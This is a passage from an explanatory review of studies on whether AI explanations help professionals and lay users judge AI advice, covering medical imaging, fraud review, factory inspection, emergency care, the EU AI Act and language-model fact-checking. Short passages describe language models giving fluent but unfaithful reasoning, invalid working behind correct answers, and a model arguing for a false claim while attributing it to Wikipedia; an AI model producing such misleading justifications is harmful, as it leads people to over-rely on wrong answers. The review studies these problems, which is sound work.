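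The conclusion that under-reliance is worse should therefore hold for novices across a wide range of AI systems, but for experts it may depend on the system's accuracy. Given the trade-off between RAIR and RSR, an explanation that only makes advice more persuasive could help novices but harm experts. The table also counts every mistake equally, so the conclusion could change if one type of mistake consisted mostly of missed bleeds.

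### Years of experience

The X-ray experiments compared specialists with doctors from other fields. Researchers can also compare people within one specialty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images of skin each, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with an AI's predictions, then saw the same images with both predictions and explanations. Each explanation described a feature that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles and marked where it appeared.

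The dermatologists' average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% when they saw explanations. Thirty-four did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Because everyone saw the images without explanations first, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the images again.

The gain had almost no correlation with years of experience among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis (−0.08, where 0 means no relationship). The 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.33 to 0.17, rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate tendency for less experienced dermatologists to gain more. Individual gains were also hard to measure because there were only 16 images. Changing one diagnosis moves a dermatologist's score by more than six points, over twice the average gain.

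An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that more experienced dermatologists gained more from explanations. It defined experience by how often people used dermoscopy, the technique that produces the magnified images, and whether they did research on it. Chanda and colleagues think the different definitions might explain the different results. Another possible reason is that the earlier system showed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones, while the newer one showed only the feature it was most confident about. Sorting good reasons from doubtful ones may take skill, so a simpler display could help less experienced dermatologists catch up.

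In an analysis of 46 dermatologists that excluded outliers, those with more experience fixed their eyes on fewer points in the images, both with explanations (a correlation of −0.31) and without (−0.44). So experience can change how people search an image without changing how much an explanation improves their diagnosis.

AI's effect also varies between radiologists and sometimes makes their readings less accurate, according to a 2024 analysis by Yu, Moehring and colleagues. The analysis, described in Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently*, used data from the same research group as Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment. The researchers don't yet fully understand which individual differences matter.

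*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Researchers had examined expertise more often than any other factor, in 34 of the studies.

| Who improved more with AI | Studies |
|---|---|
| Experts and non-experts improved to a similar degree | 9 |
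| Non-experts improved more | 6 |
| Experts improved more | 2 |

The three counts add up to 17, although the review elsewhere gives the total as 16. Yu and colleagues' analysis is one of the nine. These studies compared people with and without AI, so the counts don't show who gains more from explanations. In one study in the review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, the opposite of what the title of the 2023 X-ray paper might lead us to expect.

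Jackson and colleagues suggest that expertise mainly affects how readily people accept advice. Of ten studies that measured this, five found that experts followed the AI less often, and the other five found no clear relationship. Experts who are harder to persuade benefit less from correct advice but are also misled less often by incorrect advice. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI.

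### Journalists and crowd workers

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 27 journalists with 406 crowd workers. Participants judged whether news articles were true, saw a simulated AI's rating and then judged again. The explanations varied between versions of the system and included highlighted passages and short written reasons.

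Written reasons improved the crowd workers' performance but not the journalists'. Explanations also made the system seem more useful, understandable and trustworthy, and could lead crowd workers to trust it blindly when it was wrong. Written reasons had a similarly mixed effect in the tutoring experiment described earlier.

The difference may be because the written reasons could include facts from outside the article. For example, a crowd worker who learns that a quoted minister left office years ago can reject the story, but a journalist may have known that already. The researchers used idealised explanations written by people to represent what a future system might produce. Real systems can get the facts wrong, and a journalist might be more likely to notice.

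The study may also have found no significant benefit for journalists because it included so few of them. If scores varied equally in both groups, the margin of error would be almost four times as large for the 27 journalists as for the 406 crowd workers. A benefit of the same size in both groups that the study had an 80% chance of detecting among crowd workers would have had only about an 11% chance of being significant among journalists. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that journalists didn't benefit.

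### Why the findings conflict

"Expert" meant something different in almost every experiment.

| Experiment | Experts | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, head scans | Radiologists | Other doctors and medical trainees |
| Gaube and colleagues, X-rays with arrows | Radiologists | Doctors in internal or emergency medicine |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin images | Dermatologists with more years of experience | Dermatologists with fewer |
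| Schmitt and colleagues, news articles | Journalists | Crowd workers |

An emergency doctor who counts as a novice compared with a radiologist still knows far more about X-rays than a crowd worker. A dermatologist in their first year of practice would count as an expert in any study that included doctors from other fields.

Studies that compare different levels of expertise could get opposite results even if explanations affected everyone in a consistent way. Someone who has never seen a brain scan may get nothing from a heatmap because they can't tell blood from calcium. A junior doctor may get a lot from it, and a senior radiologist may have already seen everything it marks. A study comparing the newcomer with the junior doctor would find that expertise increases the benefit, while a study comparing the junior doctor with the radiologist would find that it reduces the benefit. No experiment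 described here covered the whole range, so this is a conjecture.

Ceiling effects also make experts' gains hard to see. In the X-ray experiment with arrows, radiologists were right on 88% of cases when they had advice from a supposed colleague without arrows, which left them at most 12 points to gain. On the one X-ray that many participants got wrong, arrows seem to have helped radiologists considerably. Gaube and colleagues see this as a sign that the easier cases hid a benefit, but they also suggest that radiologists may not need arrows once they know from a written diagnosis what to look for. One difficult X-ray is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. Making all the cases harder would leave more room for improvement, but they would no longer resemble a radiologist's normal work.

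Many conflicts probably come from how researchers compare groups. They often test separately whether an explanation helps novices and whether it helps experts, then conclude that expertise matters if only one result is significant. Suppose an explanation helps both groups equally, and a study has a 50% chance of detecting the benefit in each. Half of such studies would find a significant benefit in only one group, by chance. If the groups were the same size, that group would be the novices or the experts equally often. If the expert group were much smaller, as with the journalists, it would nearly always be the novices.

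Conversely, some of the nine studies in which experts and non-experts improved to a similar degree may have been too small to detect a difference. Counting studies can't resolve this, because a study that estimates the difference to within one point counts the same as one that estimates it to within 20. A meta-analysis of the differences would give more weight to the more precise estimates.

### Knowledge of AI

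AI expertise could make people more sceptical of explanations, since they may know that a convincing heatmap can be unfaithful. It could also make them more trusting, if they take a technical display as a sign that the system works properly.

Few experiments have separated AI expertise from task expertise. In the X-ray experiment with arrows, doctors rated their general knowledge of AI on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with 34% higher odds of a right answer, after adjusting for whether the doctor was a radiologist. But every right answer in that experiment meant accepting the advice, so doctors who felt they knew more about AI may simply have been more willing to follow it. A single self-rating of general AI knowledge also doesn't measure whether a doctor understands what the arrows mean.

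Jackson and colleagues found only a few other medical studies of AI knowledge. In one, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it. In another, clinicians who were more familiar with AI thought the tool was more useful, but those who knew more about AI performed worse. A third found that AI knowledge had no effect on performance. These results give no reason to assume that AI expertise protects people from misleading explanations.

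Researchers could test the effect of understanding heatmaps in an experiment, because the basics can be taught quickly, whereas clinical training takes years. The hospital could randomly assign half of its specialists and half of its trainees to a short lesson on what heatmaps show and how they can mislead. The rest would get a lesson of the same length on another subject. Everyone would then read scans with and without heatmaps. The results would show whether the lesson changes the effect of heatmaps, and whether it does so only for people who already read scans well.

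Such a study would also need to check what participants already knew about AI, which healthcare researchers rarely report. It would need to measure their familiarity with the particular detector separately.

### People who think they are experts

Some studies measure expertise by asking people how good they are, which partly measures confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used this kind of measure in a preregistered online experiment on how people respond to an AI that sometimes declines to give advice.

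The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had two good options and at least two bad ones. People chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation with its reasoning, and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. For the other, it gave no advice on two decisions, which the researchers picked at random from the third through the sixth. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone and always recommended a good option that the person had not chosen.

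| Acceptance of advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI had sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Among people with high perceived expertise, acceptance was 15.1 percentage points higher when the AI had sometimes declined. Among the others, it was 5.3 points lower, but this drop was not significant. In a test planned in advance, Wolczynski and colleagues found that the effect differed between the groups (p = 0.016). The result was similar when they treated perceived expertise as a continuous scale. Testing the difference directly gives much better evidence of it than finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other.

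Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's recommendations with their own judgement. When the AI gave advice every time, these people became less receptive to it as the experiment went on, although it was always sound. People who felt less capable may have found the task itself tiring and the advice a relief. Questionnaires about mental effort supported this account, but people filled them in after making their decisions, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain.

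The two groups also differed in other ways. When the AI gave one group no advice, it recommended the second good option to the other group, even to people who had already picked the first. People who chose well may have found this needless contradiction irritating. The researchers also told the group with the selective AI that it would give advice when that was likely to help, which may have made its later recommendations seem more important. A hospital whose AI sometimes withheld advice, but which didn't give users this message, might not get the same result.

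Accepting the advice did not always improve a decision, because a person could switch from one good option to the other. Exploratory results suggest that people with high perceived expertise also accepted more advice that improved their decisions, and became more accurate. But the AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether its occasional silence would also have made people more willing to follow incorrect advice. And because the AI always gave its reasoning when it advised, we don't know how much the reasoning contributed.

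The people in the top group may not have been good at financial decisions. In medicine, a study that sorted people by perceived expertise would rank a confident trainee above a cautious consultant, even though the consultant is more skilled. Researchers could measure both perceived expertise and skill, and check which better predicts how people respond to an explanation.

### What a study of expertise needs to report

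Researchers should report how they decided who was an expert, and how accurate each group was without AI on similar cases. A job title is a poor substitute for measured accuracy. If the "experts" were no more accurate than the "novices", any difference in how they used an explanation must come from something other than skill at the task. If the experts were much more accurate, readers need to know how many mistakes the experts had left to correct.

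The main results should show the explanation's effect on each group, separately for correct and incorrect advice, and how much that effect differed between the groups, with a confidence interval for each figure. The table shows how the invented hospital study might report the effect of a heatmap on accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the AI's label alone.

| | Correct label | Incorrect label |
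|---|---|---|
| Trainees | +6 (2 to 10) | −8 (−16 to 0) |
| Specialists | +2 (−1 to 5) | −3 (−10 to 4) |
| Trainees minus specialists | +4 (−1 to 9) | −5 (−16 to 6) |

Both intervals in the last row include zero, so the hospital doesn't yet know whether trainees and specialists respond differently to heatmaps. It could say that heatmaps seem to help trainees when the label is correct. Researchers who looked only at the first column could report that heatmaps help trainees and not specialists, because only the trainees' gain is significant, but the last row doesn't support that claim.

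RAIR and RSR for each group would help explain any difference that a larger study found. If trainees gained more but the two rates changed by the same amounts in both groups, trainees would have gained more only because they started with more mistakes. The study should also report how many people were in each group, how many incorrect labels they saw, what they knew about AI, and whether they had used the detector before.

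Readers also need to know the AI's accuracy, because it can determine which group fares better. If the detector is right 80% of the time, the estimates in the table imply that trainees would gain 3.2 points overall and specialists 1 point. If it is right only half the time, trainees would lose 1 point and specialists half a point.

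## What changes when professionals use explanations in their normal work?

A study can recruit the right experts and still give them an artificial task. In the invented hospital study, the readers would work through scans chosen by researchers, without interruptions or any risk to patients. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* that a realistic test needs the real task, real data, real users and a design that can isolate what the explanation adds.

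Experiments often simplify the task. They may change how often each kind of case comes up, and people who expect one bad case in twenty probably search differently from people who expect ten in twenty. They may also restrict what participants can do. An unsure radiologist can normally order another scan or ask a colleague. An explanation might change how often they do so, but a study that accepts only "bleed" or "no bleed" could not detect this. Many studies count all errors equally, even if one kind does far more harm than another. People at work are also short of time, get interrupted and can often ignore the tool.

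Even a study that is realistic in these respects needs to test the AI without explanations to show what the explanations add. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists used records from real operations to judge the risk of dangerously low blood oxygen. The results suggested that an AI with explanations could improve their decisions, but none of the anaesthetists used the AI without explanations.

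### Fraud review with an even mix of cases

A large online retailer may use a model to score purchases for fraud risk. The system automatically approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, and human analysts review those in between. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on this task with three professional analysts, real purchases and the retailer's existing model.

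The analysts first judged 200 purchases using only details such as the shipping address and billing email. They then judged 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came in equal numbers from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. Half of the purchases were fraudulent.

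| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

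The score made analysts faster but much less accurate. Explanations seem to have recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but none of the three gains was statistically significant, even at the study's lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant, but Jesus and colleagues did not report it as such.

The analysts clearly tended to approve purchases, although their accuracy of 51% looks like guessing. With the score, they approved about 78% of purchases. That would be reasonable in their normal work, where most of the purchases they review are legitimate. They may have carried this expectation into the experiment, where half were fraudulent.

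### The second fraud experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, but made the design closer to the analysts' normal work.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Possible actions | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
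| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Money lost |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The irrelevant explanations listed details such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

The new measure, Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), is the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer. Let *F* be the dollar value of the frauds they approve, *B* the value of the legitimate purchases they block, and *L* the value of all legitimate purchases. Then:

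PDR = (*α* × *F* + (*β* + *δ* × *λ*) × *B*) ÷ ((1 + *λ*) × *L*)

The researchers estimated the other terms from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts:

- *α* = 3. An approved fraud costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the card's owner, pays fees and may attract more fraud. (The paper prints this as −3, but it has to count as a positive loss here.)
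- *λ* = 3. A customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one.
- *β* = 0.5. A customer whose purchase is blocked has a 50% chance of giving up on it.
- *δ* = 0.1. The same customer has a 10% chance of never coming back.

Blocking a legitimate purchase therefore costs 0.8 times its value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Suppose an analyst reviews one legitimate purchase and one fraud, each for $100. The possible revenue is $400, from the legitimate sale and that customer's future purchases. Approving both loses $300, a PDR of 75%. Declining both loses $80, a PDR of 20%. Accuracy is 50% either way. If the fraud had been for only $20, approving both would have lost $60, a PDR of 15%, which is less than declining both would have lost.

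The researchers assumed that senior analysts always reach the right decision, so an escalated purchase counts as correct but adds ten minutes to the decision time.

| Analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 s |
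| SHAP as well | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 s |
| TreeInterpreter as well | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 s |
| LIME as well | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 s |
| Random features as well | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 s |
| Irrelevant features as well | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 s |

This time the score made analysts more accurate. It did not significantly reduce the money lost, because the improvement came from blocking fewer legitimate purchases, and blocking a legitimate purchase is the cheaper kind of mistake. Analysts with the score also decided 28 seconds faster on average. About 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer purchases, since each escalation added ten minutes to the decision time.

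No explanation method significantly changed money lost, accuracy or escalations compared with showing the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds. Random and irrelevant features produced results similar to those of real explanations. Yet analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

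The choice of measure matters. Analysts who saw LIME explanations were the most accurate but also lost the most money, although these differences could be due to chance. Accuracy means little when fraud is rare, because someone who approved every purchase would catch no fraud and still be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the more realistic design. But they changed several features at once, so we can't tell which mattered. The new measure can't be the whole reason, because explanations didn't improve accuracy in the second experiment either. The simplest possibility is that the gains in the first experiment were due to chance, since they weren't statistically significant.

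In the second experiment, analysts caught about 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. The difference of roughly ten points has a margin of error of about 16 points, so explanations may have made no difference or may have led analysts to miss many more frauds. The margin is wide because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, compared with 100 or 150 in the first experiment. The new samples were larger, but fraud occurred in them at its real rate.

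The order of the conditions is another problem. Analysts saw the details alone first, then the score, then SHAP, with the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then. The study also had only three analysts, all the retailer had available for this work, so the results may not apply to analysts elsewhere.

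Even the second experiment differed from the analysts' normal work. One analyst found it much less stressful because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available. Some seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have on live purchases. The analysts also said that managers often change what they should prioritise, for example during the Black Friday sales, so no single formula captures the analysts' goals.

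Neither experiment can show whether explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong. The analysts reviewed purchases on which the model was unsure, and a middling score isn't a recommendation to approve or decline.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found a clear benefit from explanations. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects. They had 35 minutes, about ten seconds per board, to match their normal pace. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

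In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays online, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap. In both experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, a higher share than the participants would normally see.

The table uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items people found and the share of good items they cleared.

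| | Workers, score | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers who saw heatmaps followed correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often than those who didn't. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

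The radiologists also improved without taking longer. They did not find more lesions, but the published figures imply that they correctly cleared 77% of healthy X-rays, compared with 68% without explanations. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which helped overall because it was usually right. Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations made experts more likely to overrule the AI's mistakes, but their figures support this only for the factory.

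The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so the last row of the table is based on just those few cases.

On average, the workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73% of them outperformed it. The radiologists' balanced accuracy with heatmaps was also slightly higher than the AI's 82.2%, because they found many more lesions. But they also raised many more false alarms, so they gave the right answer for only about 79% of the X-rays, compared with 90% for the AI. Whether the radiologists did better than the AI depends on how many false alarms a hospital would accept to find one more lesion.

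Heatmaps helped factory workers, but feature lists did not seem to help fraud analysts. A worker who looks at the area the heatmap highlights can see that a component is missing and can compare the board with the faultless one. An analyst who learns that the billing email raised the risk score still doesn't know whether the purchase is fraudulent. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer. The cases also differed in that the analysts reviewed only purchases that were difficult for the model, while the factory's AI was right on 195 of 200 boards.

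Expertise seems to have mattered less. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory staff. This 1.4-point difference is small relative to the uncertainty in the factory result.

The factory experiment was realistic in that experienced staff inspected real products, used an interface like the one they knew and earned only their normal wage. The main analysis left out six people who ran out of time, and who may have coped worst with the pressure. Including them and the other excluded participants did not change the conclusions.

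### When doctors can ignore the tool

In most experiments, everyone sees the AI's output on every case, but doctors in a hospital may have to open a separate program to get it. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, Yesil (2026) describes a trial published in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several language models. For four weeks, doctors in one unit of an emergency department could use the system while a parallel unit worked as usual. The two units treated 1,138 patients.

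Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 10% eight hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil blames fatigue, which could explain the decline within a shift. But every week has early and late hours, so fatigue doesn't readily explain the decline over four weeks. Some doctors may have decided that the system wasn't worth the time once they were familiar with it. Doctors still used it sometimes, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

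The trial tested the whole system, so it is evidence about the use of AI advice and not about explanations. But an optional explanation can help only when professionals open it. Suppose a heatmap raises accuracy by three percentage points on the scans for which doctors open it. If they open it for a random 30% of scans, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 points. The gain would be larger if they opened it mainly for the scans where it helps most.

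### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Professionals sometimes resist an AI's mistakes even when it gives no explanation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen calls about possible child maltreatment. An algorithm showed the screeners risk scores, some of which were wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

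They probably managed this because they had other information. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the system had miscalculated inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services, but the screeners could look up the correct history in their own data systems. If an experiment had shown them only the algorithm's inputs, they would have lost their best way to catch the mistakes, and the researchers might have concluded that they couldn't catch them. For the same reason, a test of the bleed detector should let radiologists see the earlier scans and notes they normally consult.

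This evidence is about scores, not explanations. It also shows only that screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones, so they may still have followed many of the wrong ones.

### Does seeing the outcome correct over-reliance?

People who use an AI for months might learn from experience when to distrust it. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in their normal work they regularly hear about their mistakes, but the experiment did not allow this feedback.

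Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated fictional patients with a fictional disease. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact, the drug worked no better for one group than for the other.

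At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference in recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to patients labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
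| Gave the drug to patients labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for patients labelled highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for patients labelled less sensitive | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The figures for treatment decisions are averages over all 60 patients, so they include early choices, when physicians had seen few outcomes. The final ratings are better evidence because physicians gave them after seeing all 60 outcomes. They still thought the drug worked better for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also thought an ineffective drug worked.

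In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the AI's label look right. They gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To discover the mistake, physicians had to compare treated patients across the two groups, not just the overall recovery rates. This effect can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physicians did.

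Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study found out after each book review whether the AI had been right, and they seem to have learned to rely on it less. The physicians, by contrast, could not tell from a single recovery whether a label was correct, so they had to combine many outcomes. Feedback at work is often similarly inconclusive, or missing. For instance, a retailer that blocks a purchase may never find out whether it was legitimate.

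Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was very artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories. They also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, so deferring to it may have been sensible at first. Nobody saw an explanation for the labels, so the experiments can't show whether one would have helped physicians discover the mistake or made the labels more convincing.

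### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

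The Act names over-reliance as a risk but sets no limit on how often users may follow incorrect advice. It requires developers to test high-risk systems, but it doesn't require them to measure over-reliance among the intended users or compare decisions with and without an explanation.

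## Do explanations written by language models help people judge the answers?

Language models seem to make it easy to interpret their output in the way the AI Act requires, because users can ask for reasons and get them in plain English. These explanations differ from heatmaps and feature lists in ways that could make people better or worse at judging the answers.

A language model writes both the answer and the reasons for it, whereas a heatmap usually comes from a separate method, such as Grad-CAM. One error in the model can therefore produce both a wrong answer and an argument supporting it. The reasons are fluent whether or not they are right. Developers also train these models partly on people's ratings of their responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Training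 may therefore favour reasons that satisfy readers over reasons that help them find mistakes. But users can ask a language model follow-up questions, which a heatmap doesn't allow.

The text also doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer, even when it is a reasoning trace, the working that some models write out before they answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school maths problems whose steps a program can check exactly. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working, so a reader who checked the steps might have rejected a correct answer. The experiment didn't measure faithfulness, since a model may do useful computation that it doesn't write down. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly show users a summary of the trace, which is further removed from how the model reached its answer.

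### Fact-checking with explanations or evidence

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people online to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group of 16 saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both of these, or two explanations that argued for and against the claim. The explanations drew on the same passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

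| People saw | Accuracy on claims where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy on claims where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the verdict was wrong, people with the explanation did worse than people with no help. Adding the passages to the explanation made no significant difference, even though people took the time to read them. No group saw the verdict without reasons, so the verdict alone may have caused much of the harm.

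Compared with the ordinary explanation, arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. At ChatGPT's error rate, that is a net loss of about six points. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, two-sided arguments would improve accuracy overall only if the model was wrong more than 40% of the time.

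A model that has to argue both sides must sometimes argue for a falsehood. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. When arguing against the claim, the model correctly stated that he ranked fifth, but when arguing for it, the model repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia.

### Adding sources

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment that included answers without explanations. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and showed them an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were correct, half had an explanation and half had links to three sources, in every combination.

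| The AI's answer came with | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with the AI by about nine points when it was correct and seven when it was incorrect, averaged over answers with and without sources. Most of this increase seems to be a greater readiness to agree, whether or not the AI was right. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by six points and lowered agreement with incorrect ones by ten, which suggests better judgement. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with incorrect answers.

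Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, and participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Many of those who agreed with the AI's incorrect answers may already have held the same wrong view, so the 78% agreement rate doesn't mean that the AI misled 78% of people.

The best format depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, where the AI was right half the time, people were most accurate with sources alone (53%). If the AI were right 80% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would be right 65% of the time with sources alone, 66% with an explanation alone and 69% with both.

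People opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was incorrect, those who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to do so. The sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike some citations that language models produce. The physicians who used CORA were much more likely to abandon correct answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's incorrect advice.

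Contradictions were another warning sign. Three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with incorrect answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. With only three such questions, something else about them may explain the difference. But in Si and colleagues' experiment, the most common reason people gave for resisting a wrong explanation was that they had noticed a contradiction. This cue will become less useful if newer models make mistakes without contradicting themselves.

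### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus tested written explanations on two very different tasks. They recruited university students and paid them for each right answer.

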